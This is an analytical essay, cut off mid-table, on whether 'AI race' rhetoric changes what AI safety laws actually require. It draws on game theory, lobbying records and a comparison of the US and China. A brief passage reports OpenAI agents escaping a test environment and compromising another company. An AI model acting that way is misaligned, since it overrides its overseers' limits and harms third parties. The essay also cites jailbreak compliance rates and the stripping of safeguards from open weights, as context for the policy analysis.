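# Competitive Framing of AI Safety Regulation and Its Effect on What Gets Regulated

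## What the question asks and how to read a rule for its content

Since about 2017, governments have published national plans for artificial intelligence, many of which describe a contest. In 2017, China set out to become the world leader in the field. The European Union promised in 2018 to "lead the way", and in early 2019 President Trump launched an American strategy to "accelerate the nation's leadership in AI". Smuha (2021) noted in *From a ‘Race to AI’ to a ‘Race to AI Regulation’* that all of them claimed to be leading at something already.

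Governments now use the language of competition when they write rules for AI companies. The question is whether this language changes what the rules contain. A government that talks about winning might spend more on data centres and export promotion than it otherwise would, and do less about AI that helps someone build a biological weapon or that escapes its developer's control. Or the language might affect only how the rules are presented.

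A rule's stated aim cannot settle this, because legislators write it partly to win support and can attach almost any duties to it. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 safety law for the largest AI developers, is an example. Its text, archived in AGORA's online collection of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), opens with the finding that California "is leading the world" in AI innovation, but the duties that follow concern catastrophic risk.

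### Two prizes

Competitive framing means presenting AI policy as a contest between countries to build the strongest AI or to set the technical and legal requirements that other countries end up following. Setting those requirements is called standard-setting. The US government combines both goals on its *AI Action Plan* web page, where it announces a "race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence" and adds that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem "will set the global standards".

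Safety rules affect a country's chances differently depending on which prize it is competing for. A test that delays a release by three months sets back a country trying to build the strongest model by that long, but a country that wants others to copy its rulebook needs to have rules.

Governments' motives are also mixed. According to a summary by PEASEC, a German research group, Stefka Schmid and colleagues examined in a 2025 article whether AI is an "arms race" or an "innovation race". They found a middle ground, in which governments treat innovation as a contribution to national security and combine economic and security interests with a wish for status. Governments also have opportunities to cooperate with other countries but rarely use them.

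Competitive framing is a way of talking, whereas regulatory competition occurs when jurisdictions adjust their rules in response to each other's, to attract business or gain influence. Smuha traces the idea of regulatory competition to the economist Charles Tiebout, who in 1956 described towns competing for residents through local policies. Such competition can strengthen protections (a "race to the top") or remove them to please companies (a "race to the bottom"). In theory, the good outcome depends on several conditions, one of which is that a jurisdiction's rules do not cause serious harm to its neighbours. A pathogen that spread from a country with lax rules would violate that condition. Framing and competition can also occur separately, since ministers can talk of a race without changing their rules, or quietly undercut a neighbour's rules.

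### What the rules can be about

Industrial policy is government action to build up a domestic industry, such as subsidies, faster permits, procurement and export promotion. The American plan of July 2025, archived as AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), contains many such measures. It directs officials to help create a financial market in computing power, so that start-ups need not sign long contracts with the biggest cloud companies, and to issue tax guidance that lets employers reimburse employees for AI training tax-free.

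Catastrophic-risk controls are rules aimed at mass-casualty misuse or loss of control of AI, such as required tests, incident reports or the power to stop a release. California's legislators set the threshold for a catastrophe at a single incident in which a model materially contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also result from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be a serious crime if a person did it, such as murder or theft.

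Controls of this kind usually apply to frontier models, which *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) treats as the part of general-purpose AI at or near the state of the art. Sources disagree on a more precise definition. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists competing definitions based on relative capability, risk and training compute, along with the opinion that the term is hype. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which reports that definition, prefers to include any model or system no more than a year behind the best.

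Definitions like these change as the technology does, which makes them awkward in a statute, because a company wants to know before it starts training a model whether the law will apply. Some laws therefore use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a model falls under a rule. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetical operations carries "systemic risk", and it adds duties for the model's developer. California's threshold is 10²⁶ operations.

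A fixed compute threshold quickly becomes outdated. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the computation used in frontier training has doubled about every six months. At that pace, the tenfold gap between the European and Californian thresholds amounts to about 20 months of growth. A fixed threshold also captures less than it used to. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that developers now rely more on reinforcement learning, a separate stage of training after the first large run, and on extra computation when the model is in use. California's total includes the computation for reinforcement learning but not the computation used when the model runs.

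The choice of definition decides part of what a government regulates. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order (archived as AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, 2026) under which the director of the National Security Agency identifies "covered frontier models" by their cyber capabilities, with no compute threshold. A model that excelled at designing toxins but was poor at hacking could fall outside that category.

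### Sorting the clauses

A purpose clause is the part of a legal text that states its aims and binds no one. An operative clause orders, permits, funds or forbids something. Talk of an AI race mostly belongs in the purpose clause, and many American laws have one. Shobe's *Enacted Legislative Findings and Purposes* examined 6,680 federal laws from 1985 to 2011 and found opening statements of findings or purposes in 21 percent of them, and in 63 percent of those at least twenty pages long. Political staff write these passages against the advice of Congress's nonpartisan drafters, and Shobe compares them to a press release. New Zealand's drafting guidance, *Designing purpose provisions and statements of principle*, states that one use of a purpose clause is to signal a change of policy.

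Judges occasionally use a statute's findings to interpret it, so "binds no one" is slightly too strong. Congress votes on the findings and the president signs them, so they are law. In *King v. Burwell* (2015), the Supreme Court's majority used findings in the 2010 health care law to interpret a disputed provision. A judge could read a vague safety duty more narrowly because the statute opens with a promise of leadership.

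Researchers who code AI laws already set the opening passages aside. In *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*, Arnold, Schiff and colleagues instruct their annotators to consider only operative text, so the archive excludes any bill that mentions AI only in its "findings of Congress."

Even outside the preamble, naming a danger is a long way from doing something about it. Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, used scores that a language model assigned to 684 federal documents, some enacted and some only proposed. Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm came up in 112 of them, of which 48 set out measures in any detail. For AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones, the figures were 38 and 10. In no risk category did more than half of the documents that raised the risk treat it in detail. Hung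 and colleagues suspect "symbolic governance" in some cases, though they allow that brevity can also be deliberate flexibility. (Their category "competitive dynamics", with 251 documents, treats competition as a risk. It is no count of how many documents use race talk.)

Legal force varies just as much. Schwab and colleagues examined rules for general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions outside the United States and China, and found that only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law. They also drew the same distinction at a finer level, separating provisions that directly address a risk from those that only cite it as a reason for acting.

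So the way to read an AI rule for its content is to note the purpose clauses, since the framing shows there, and then put them to one side. For each clause that remains, ask who must do what, and what happens if they don't. Then sort the clauses into four kinds:

- Industrial policy.
- Trade and security measures against rivals, such as export controls. In the 2025 plan, American officials are also to test Chinese models for censorship and gather intelligence on foreign frontier projects.
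- Rules on everyday harms, such as discrimination in hiring, fraud and loss of privacy.
- Catastrophic-risk controls.

Some clauses don't fit neatly into any category. Smuha divides regulation into "enabling" measures, such as subsidies, and "protective" ones, such as disclosure duties, but warns that one regime can do both. The 2025 plan funds research on how to understand and control AI systems, partly so that the military can rely on them. That money could make later safety controls work better, but it puts no duty on any developer, so it is more accurate to record it as a borderline case than as a control. The absence of a rule should be recorded too. Smuha argues that a government that decides against a law still makes a regulatory choice, because it leaves the matter to the market and to the designers.

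### Four ways a rule can shift

Telling whether a rule's content has changed requires comparing two texts, either an earlier and a later version or a repealed rule and its replacement. Four kinds of change matter here.

- Displacement: industrial-policy measures take the place of safety controls. New subsidies alongside intact controls do not count.
- Narrowing: safety controls remain but cover fewer hazards, for example only cyberattacks.
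- Softening: binding duties become voluntary, or nobody enforces them.
- Blocking: one authority stops another from adopting safety controls. In the United States the legal means is preemption, by which federal law overrides state law.

All four names describe a loss of control over catastrophic risk. Control can also increase, as when a voluntary test becomes compulsory or a cyber rule is extended to cover biology, and a fair reader has to record these changes just as carefully.

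An invented bill shows the steps more clearly than real texts do. Later sections apply the same steps to American executive orders and plans, state laws and bills in Congress, texts from the European Union, Britain and China, and summit declarations. Suppose a legislature debates a "National AI Leadership Act". Its purpose clause is "to win the race for AI and set the standards the world will follow", and this wording stays the same in every version. The operative clauses change as the bill moves through the legislature.

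| First version | Final version | Kind of content | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers must test models above 10²⁶ operations for biological weapons help, cyberattacks and loss of control | Developers must test for cyberattacks only | Catastrophic-risk control | Narrowing |
| Developers must report serious incidents within 15 days or pay a fine | Developers may report incidents if they wish | Catastrophic-risk control | Softening |
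| A safety office gets $50 million and the power to stop a release | An export office gets the $50 million, and nobody can stop a release | Catastrophic-risk control, then industrial policy | Displacement |
| States may require stricter tests | States may not require tests of their own | Catastrophic-risk control | Blocking, by preemption |
| The government pays a fifth of the cost of new data centres | Unchanged | Industrial policy | None |
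| Exporters need a licence to sell advanced chips to a named rival | Unchanged | Trade and security measure | None |
| Employers must tell applicants when software screens them | Unchanged | Rule on everyday harms | None |

In the final version, the only duty developers have left concerning catastrophic risk is to test for cyberattacks. Someone who read only the purpose clause would miss this change, and so would someone who counted topics, since the final version still has passages on testing and incidents.

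The comparison does not show why the drafters made the changes. They may have had a foreign rival in mind, listened to a lobbyist, or needed two more votes in committee. There are four competing views of the cause in real cases. Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that race talk pushes safety rules aside by making oversight look like a handicap in a contest the country must not lose. Another view is that staying ahead is itself the safety policy, since the leading country can decide how carefully to build the most powerful systems. A more hopeful view, close to Smuha's, is that rivalry can bring safety rules into law, because customers want AI they can trust and other governments may adopt the first workable rulebook. The sceptical view is that company interests, domestic institutions and party politics produce both the speeches and the rules, so the wording is not the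 cause.

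## The view that race talk pushes safety rules aside

The worry about race talk is nearly as old as the national AI plans. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, treated a race to build powerful AI and talk of such a race as separate sources of danger. The dangers they listed included corner-cutting on safety and governance, and a greater chance of conflict. They thought the talk had some basis. Industry research groups were competing for a small pool of talent, and China had just announced its ambitions. But they wanted researchers to look for other ways of describing AI development that would encourage cooperation.

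Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). By then the story had become the more specific claim that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or beats people at most cognitive tasks, would gain a lead no rival could ever close. He calls this story a "dangerous fiction" because it distorts what is happening and could start the race it describes, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, whose author is writing a paper with him.

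Abiri argues that the race story turns into policy when officials come to believe that every extra month of speed does more for national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. He calls this belief the "Regulation Sacrifice". An official who holds it can agree that a safety test would prevent accidents and still drop the test, because the month it takes counts as ground lost to China. Abiri himself thinks that deregulation makes a country less secure. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes an extreme form of this reasoning, in which officials tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI because they find it unacceptable to lag behind a rival.

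In 2025 the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of large technology companies, found that advocates of industrial policy present it as the alternative to regulation and as a more suitable job for government. One of its examples is the National AI Research Resource, a federal pilot programme. Supporters first presented the programme as a counterweight to the concentration of resources in a few companies, but President Biden treated it as a project for national competitiveness in a 2024 memorandum. The programme was public investment both before and after the memorandum, so the example shows a change of purpose rather than investment displacing regulation.

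### A game between two countries

A race to the bottom can leave every country with weaker rules than any of them wanted, because each government weakens its own rules when it expects others to do the same. With AI, governments are tempted to do this mostly to save the time that safety tests take.

A small game shows the reasoning. Two countries each choose strict or lax AI safety rules without knowing the other's choice. The payoffs are invented, and higher is better. Each cell gives country A's payoff, then country B's.

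| | B is strict | B is lax |
|---|---|---|
| A is strict | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A is lax | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both countries do best when both are strict, getting 4 each, since AI is then safer everywhere and neither falls behind. If both are lax, they share the danger and get 2 each. If only one is strict, it gets the worst result, 0, because it accepts delays and falls behind but is still exposed to its rival's accidents. The lax rival gets 3 rather than 4 because its own AI is more dangerous.

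Suppose A's officials think B will be strict with probability *p*. Strict rules then give A an average payoff of 4*p*, and lax rules give 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*. Strict rules are therefore the better choice only if *p* is greater than two thirds. For example, strict rules average 3.2 and lax rules 2.8 when *p* is 0.8, but the averages are 2.0 and 2.5 when *p* is 0.5.

The technology, its dangers and B's real plans are the same in both cases, and only the officials' estimate differs. So a speech that persuades them that the rival won't restrain itself can change the policy even if the speech is wrong. B's officials can reason the same way. When they hear that A is determined to win, they lower their estimate of A's restraint, and the forecast that B won't restrain itself can come true even if it was false at first. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues against racing on the similar ground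 that a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race.

Under this arithmetic, race talk changes officials' choice only if it lowers their estimate from above two thirds to below it. Lowering the estimate from 0.95 to 0.75 has no effect because strict rules are still the better choice, and officials who already put the chance at 0.3 are below the threshold before they hear any race talk. It is hard to know what estimates real officials start with.

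Many advocates of racing would reject these payoffs. If a lax country facing a strict one gets 5 instead of 3, because being alone in the lead is worth more than shared safety, then lax rules are the better choice whatever the country believes its rival will do. They yield 5 rather than 4 if the rival is strict, and 2 rather than 0 if the rival is lax. This is the prisoner's dilemma. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, published by the research organisation RAND, starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China in which cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the two countries end up sabotaging each other.

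Critics of racing dispute the assumption that racing ahead alone is worth more than mutual restraint. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from the usual reasons for a race, that superintelligent AI would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. It argues that these same premises make a race extremely dangerous, because racing would raise the risks of war between great powers, loss of control of the AI, and damage to liberal democracy. If the paper is right, the assumption that racing alone is worth more is hard to defend. Whether it holds depends partly on how likely a catastrophe is, and *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an online essay by a philosophy teacher, has sliders that let readers enter their own estimates.

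A shared danger does not always make rivals cautious, though. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models rivals deciding when to deploy AGI, where a catastrophe would hit all of them whoever caused it. Each player faces the same loss whether it goes first or lets another go first, so the loss cancels out when the player compares the two options. In the model, even the prospect of an enormous catastrophe therefore does not slow the race.

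### Racing among companies

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, apply similar reasoning to companies. In their model, each company divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises its chance of reaching AGI first, which is worth a great deal. Safety delays AGI but lowers the risk of "doom", a catastrophe that strikes everyone.

In the model, when more companies share the same total resources, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed. AGI then tends to arrive sooner, with a higher chance of doom when it does. Once the number of companies passes a critical level, the expected value of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative for a company, but the companies still race.

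Some invented numbers show how that can be rational. Suppose winning is worth 10, the chance of doom is 15 percent, and every company would lose 100 if doom occurred. The winner's expected payoff is 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100, or −6.5. A company that stays out while others race still expects to lose 15. If it joins as one of ten equal competitors, and its entry barely changes the risk, it expects to lose 15 and gain a tenth of 8.5, for a total of −14.15, which is slightly better than staying out. So it joins, and so do the other nine, although all ten would prefer that nobody raced. As Wioletta Dziuda told the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), they "may as well participate".

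Companies in this position have a selfish reason to want rules that bind all of them, as Ethan Bueno de Mesquita concludes about executives who ask for regulation while spending billions on development. Credible promises also help in the model, because if one company can convince the others that it will slow down, they slow down too. Limits on computing power and other resources are less reliable. More resources per company always speed up AGI's expected arrival, but in a market with few companies they can also make AGI safer, because each company has enough to invest in both speed and safety. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. A public AGI project that put safety before speed could also help.

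These proposals partly conflict with the view that race talk does harm by favouring industrial policy. Public money for a cautious developer is industrial policy, and in this model it can reduce catastrophic risk. Limiting the number of competitors is also hard to reconcile with the antitrust enforcement that AI Now wants to protect from race talk.

Other models give different results. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competition can cause a race to the bottom but can also make companies wait too long, because each wants to learn from its rivals' experiments. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two companies race indefinitely when the risk of disaster is low, but not when it is high. The companies find it harder to pace themselves when they can hide their capabilities from each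 other.

Recent events at OpenAI look more like the first model. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment (getting AI to do what people intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. OpenAI had paused some of its development in August after its agents escaped a test environment and compromised another company. In September it released GPT-6 Astra, which it described as a leap toward AGI.

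Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues' model doesn't include speeches about China, so it supports only the claim that a real race erodes safety. Looking at what people have used race talk to ask for helps show its effect.

### What companies asked for

American companies began making the race argument in 2017, the year China published its plan. Transformer and AI Now have collected many of the cases since then.

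| Year | Who made the argument | What they wanted | Kind of measure at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Sam Altman of OpenAI | Billions of dollars in government funding | Industrial policy |
| 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook | No consent rules that hold back facial recognition, and no break-up of Facebook | Privacy and antitrust rules |
| 2021 | CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google | Rejection of four antitrust bills | Antitrust rules |
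| 2021 | National Security Commission on AI, under former Google chief Eric Schmidt | More research money, five times the Pentagon's AI spending, and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment | Industrial policy and trade measures |
| 2022 | US Chamber of Commerce | Fewer burdens on companies in a federal privacy bill | Privacy rules |
| 2024 | Opponents of California's SB 1047 | No compulsory safety tests for powerful models | Catastrophic-risk controls |
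| 2025 | OpenAI | Faster construction of data centres, more government use of AI, and looser copyright rules for training data | Industrial policy and copyright |

Zuckerberg testified to the Senate in April 2018, after a scandal in which the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He warned that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would leave Americans behind their Chinese competitors. A press photographer captured his notes, which included a reply in case anyone raised breaking up Facebook. The AI Now Institute quotes the reply as "break up strengthens Chinese companies."

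The 2021 campaign against four antitrust bills relied more heavily on national security arguments. CCIA warned that the bills could expose American intellectual property and make it harder to fight foreign misinformation. Twelve former senior defence officials sent a similarly worded letter, and Politico later found that all twelve had ties to organisations funded by or linked to big technology companies. AI Now adds that the argument relied on a false picture of China, which was then tightening antitrust enforcement against Alibaba and Tencent and strengthening its data-protection law.

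The defence contractors Palantir and Scale AI cited the race with China to press for a larger Pentagon AI budget, and both won large contracts. The department's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. The timing is consistent with their argument having worked, but the Pentagon also had its own reasons for wanting AI.

OpenAI made the widest use of the argument in its March 2025 submission to the White House, after the government asked for comments on its planned AI Action Plan. By Transformer's count, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every policy proposal. Abiri quotes OpenAI's warning that the Chinese Communist Party is "determined to overtake us by 2030". Two years earlier, Altman had told senators that regulation was "essential".

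Only one row in the table concerns catastrophic-risk controls. Companies had few such controls to oppose before 2024, since SB 1047 was, according to Transformer, the first American proposal to require safety testing of powerful models before release. Companies first used the race argument against antitrust and privacy rules, and later against safety rules. The record therefore shows that people with something to gain adapted the argument to different rules, but it is much weaker evidence on whether safety rules would have passed without it.

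Race talk can support opposite policies. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has called for tighter export controls on advanced chips so that China does not build powerful AI first. Nvidia, which sells the chips, calls the controls "misguided" and argues that America wins by sharing its technology with the world.

Evidence that the argument persuades officials comes mostly from people who work in or around lobbying. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer of an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'* reports that the investor Marc Andreessen has described policymakers who favour AI regulation until he mentions China. Andreessen opposes safety regulation and has an interest in making his side look persuasive. The argument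 has also failed, as when President Biden's 2021 order on competition rejected the idea that the answer to foreign monopolies was to tolerate domestic ones.

The clearest case is President Trump's decision in May 2026 to call off the signing of an AI order hours beforehand. Under the order, companies could have voluntarily submitted their most advanced models for government testing up to 90 days before release. Trump said he called it off because America was leading China and he did not want to get in the way of that lead (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026, *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*).

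*Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) describes a last-minute campaign of phone calls to Trump by Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and David Sacks, an investor who had been Trump's AI adviser. Sacks reportedly warned that voluntary testing would work like a licensing system and that a later administration could make it compulsory. AI companies were on both sides, since Anthropic and OpenAI had supported the order. Trump signed an order on frontier models in June, so the race argument delayed federal action but did not prevent it.

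### When the fear is sincere

A reasonable objection is that many of these speakers mean what they say. Transformer accepts that some are "true believers with legitimate concerns". Boine makes a similar point about AGI in *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy*, noting that most of the people who first joined OpenAI believed in building it, although some critics dismiss AGI as hype to raise share values.

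It is hard to tell whether race talk comes from conviction or financial interest. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that the free world's survival depended on beating China to AGI, and he called for a trillion-dollar expansion of computing and energy. Shortly afterwards he started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres and now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion. Starting the fund is consistent both with believing his own forecast and with wanting to profit from other people believing it.

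In the game, an honest warning lowers the officials' estimate of the rival's restraint just as much as a cynical one. But sincere fear doesn't have to lead to lax rules. Amodei fears Chinese AI, and his company supported the testing order in May 2026. Biden's senior officials told reporters that their AI decisions were all ultimately about China. They responded mainly by restricting chip exports, and the same administration issued the AI safety order that Trump revoked on his first day back in office.

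Whether the fear is accurate matters more. If China would race ahead without safety rules whatever America did, officials would learn something true from race talk and have reason to take it into account.

### Whether China is racing toward AGI

The claim that China is racing began with its 2017 plan, which aimed for Chinese leadership in AI by 2030. Boine points out that the plan never mentioned the United States. Canada had published a strategy a few months earlier that also aimed at global leadership, but Americans singled out China's plan and read it as the start of a new Cold War.

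Chinese policy since then gives limited support to that reading. The AI+ Initiative, which Transformer calls the most comprehensive outline of China's AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It is about getting industries to use AI, with the economy and an ageing population as the most urgent concerns. The five-year plan of March 2026 mentions general AI only in a commitment to "explore development paths". The government also has not moved to concentrate computing power in one place, which a serious state project to build AGI would probably need. In The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke report that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is close, and that there is no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project.

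Some evidence points the other way. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI. Their spending is small by American standards. Zhipu has raised about $2 billion in total, whereas Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. But Chinese labs have less money to risk and fewer advanced chips, partly because of American export controls. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on computing power wouldn't make sense for them under those conditions. Their low spending may therefore reflect limited means more than lack of interest, and it could change if chips became easier to get. Published plans also wouldn't include a secret programme.

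This evidence still favors the view that China is not racing to AGI. But that argument works best against the version of the race that worried the Biden administration, and Trump's advisers mostly have a different contest in mind. Sriram Krishnan, who advises the White House on AI, has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and Sacks defines victory as a world that runs on American technology. China does compete in that contest. Kyle Chan, who studies China at the Brookings Institution, describes its developers as racing on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines. Critics writing in Lawfare argue that this version of the race has no finish line, because little about AI products would let the first company to dominate a market stay dominant.

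In the game, China's willingness to adopt strict rules matters more than its interest in AGI, because a country could ignore AGI and still let its companies release dangerous models, or pursue AGI under tight control. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke see signs of this willingness. The government has been working on a general AI law since 2023, a party resolution in 2024 proposed a system for overseeing AI security, and Chinese experts launched a counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes in February 2025. These are mostly plans and institutions, so they could justify raising the estimate of China's willingness somewhat, but not treating its restraint as certain.

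American talk and policy may also be changing what China does. Boine thinks reports of plans to exclude China from 5G networks, followed by American efforts to contain its AI industry, probably pushed Beijing toward technological self-reliance. When the White House released its AI Action Plan in July 2025, which opened with a line about a race for global dominance, Samm Sacks was in Shanghai for a conference. One Chinese participant told the group that the plan made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

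## The view that staying ahead is itself the safety policy

Supporters of the race respond that a country's laws bind only the companies within its reach. If the most dangerous AI comes from somewhere else, strict rules at home won't prevent the harm. They add that a country that has fallen behind has too little bargaining power to set safe terms for anyone. On this view, staying ahead is the first safety measure, and the others depend on it.

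Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) makes a detailed version of this case, comparing a future in which America has a commanding lead with one in which China has almost caught up. It reports that in 2025 only three of the top 13 Chinese AI labs published any safety evaluation results, and none disclosed testing whether their models would help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that one model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when a common jailbreaking technique was used to get around its safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. Chinese labs also often publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards.

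If such models were also the strongest in the world, an American testing law would not keep their abilities from terrorists. Anthropic adds that safety talks with China are most likely to succeed when America has a large advantage. The company competes with the labs it wants to hold back, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the 94 percent figure comes from a government test.

People who hold this view disagree about what leading means. Some want a lead in capability. They think democracies should build the strongest AI, hold their rivals back, and use the time gained to make the technology safe. Others want a lead in the market, with the world running on American technology under light regulation.

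### A lead in capability

The National Security Commission on AI gave an early version of the capability argument in 2021. Its *Final Report* said that advances in AI "build on themselves and confer significant first-mover advantages", and the commissioners wanted America to stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips. According to the South China Morning Post's *US must face artificial intelligence competition from China*, they thought America could compete without ending joint research or all trade in technology. Their main safety proposals concerned the government's own AI, such as better testing at the Pentagon and a public commitment that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons.

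Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* tied the lead more closely to the problem of controlling AI. One of its sections is headed "Maintaining a healthy lead will be decisive for safety". Aschenbrenner thought that aligning superhuman AI would be difficult but probably possible with enough resources, according to the *Summary of Situational Awareness*. He also feared that if China developed superhuman AI first, it might be able to set up a stable totalitarian regime worldwide.

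A country could use a lead in AI to make time for safety work. Suppose it is six months ahead of its rivals and pauses development for three months to fix a dangerous fault. It would still be three months ahead afterwards. If the fault took a year to fix, the government would have to choose between the repair and the lead. With an 18-month lead, it could take the whole year and still be six months ahead.

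According to Transformer, the "entente" Dario Amodei proposed in 2024 would have allied democracies develop AI quickly together and restrict their rivals' access to chips. Authoritarian countries could share the economic benefits if they became democracies, and would otherwise face a stronger, AI-equipped military. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) returns to the idea with more emphasis on rules. Coalition members would coordinate their controls on biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, and they would have to reject AI-powered repression at home. Amodei hopes that every country will eventually join.

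Some critics of the plan worry about AI as much as its supporters do. The physicist Max Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, calls it fundamentally flawed and contrary to America's security interests, regardless of one's views on ethics or geopolitics. The magazine *Current Affairs* objects to dividing the world simply into good democracies and bad autocracies. Amodei partly accepts that concern. He warns that democratic governments could also use AI to seize power, and he wants to ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons.

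### A world that runs on American technology

Advocates of the market branch believe America leads when other countries build on its chips, models and software. Most of the best-known ones are investors or politicians. According to Transformer, David Sacks argues that it is better to have Chinese AI run on American chips than to give China a reason to make its own chips. Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI" in an essay opposing safety regulation.

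The goal of staying ahead leads to light rules, since a product that waits for approval can lose customers to a foreign one. In May 2025 Senator Ted Cruz held a hearing called "Winning the AI Race" to look for ways to "remove restraints on the AI supply chain". Sam Altman said there that requiring approval in advance would be "disastrous". *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025), from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that favours light regulation, contrasts this hearing with a Senate hearing two years earlier, where senators and witnesses discussed licences and audits for AI developers.

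The same reasoning was still common in 2026. Senator Jim Banks told a June hearing that the leading nation "will set the terms of the world's economy" (Quaggin, 2026, *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*). In July, Republican congressman Babin presented "smart policy, not government control" as the way to win in a newspaper article, *Trump sees the China threat* (2026).

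Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further and defined safety in these terms. In April 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders invited American and Chinese scientists to the Capitol to discuss the danger of losing control of AI. Bessent accused Sanders of letting foreigners tell the United States how to regulate, Responsible Statecraft reported. He wrote that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". Sanders replied that if Trump could sit down with Xi Jinping, scientists from the two countries could too, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026).

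Bessent's remark makes safety depend on who sets the standard but doesn't specify what the standard must require, so an American standard with no safety tests would satisfy it. He did not oppose talking to China, since the two governments were then reportedly considering official AI discussions that he would lead.

### How the branches disagree about regulation

| Issue | Capability branch | Market branch |
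|---|---|---|
| What counts as leading | Democracies have much stronger models than their rivals | The world runs on American technology |
| Tests before release | Amodei wants them to be compulsory for the largest models | Sacks opposed even voluntary tests in May 2026 |
| State safety laws | Anthropic backed laws in California, New York and Illinois | Andreessen's firm paid for a campaign against California's SB 1047 |
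| Advanced chips for China | Deny them | Sell them |

The widest disagreement is over testing. Amodei compares frontier models to aircraft and wants qualified outsiders to test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed. Developers would also have to protect their weights from theft and promptly report serious incidents. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) notes that these ideas go far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington. It also predicts that critics will accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to lock in its own dominance.

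Amodei did not always want rules this strict. He had mixed feelings about SB 1047 in 2024, and until early 2026 Anthropic mostly asked for transparency, because he thought the risks were not yet clear enough to tell which tests would matter. So the capability branch does not always lead to strict rules, though it allows them.

Amodei's programme combines catastrophic-risk controls with trade measures against a rival. The market branch's programme is mostly industrial policy, along with limits on what the states may do. The two overlap on exports, since Anthropic also wants the government to promote American AI abroad. A law with the stated aim of keeping America ahead could enact either programme.

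Amodei regards the market view as a mistake carried over from the internet and telecommunications. Amodei writes that the instinct to "diffuse our technology stack around the world" treats AI as a trade issue, when its importance is closer to that of nuclear weapons. The disagreement is partly about how soon AI will have large effects. A lead in capability matters more than market share if AI soon does the work of millions of brilliant scientists and soldiers. But if AI spreads slowly, as electricity did, there may be no decisive moment to prepare for, and sales and habits matter more.

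### Whose standard wins

Bessent and Banks both assume that the leader will set the terms for everyone else. Economists and political scientists usually model standard-setting as a coordination game in which every country gains from a common standard but each prefers its own. In the example below, each cell gives country A's payoff, then country B's.

| | B uses A's standard | B uses B's standard |
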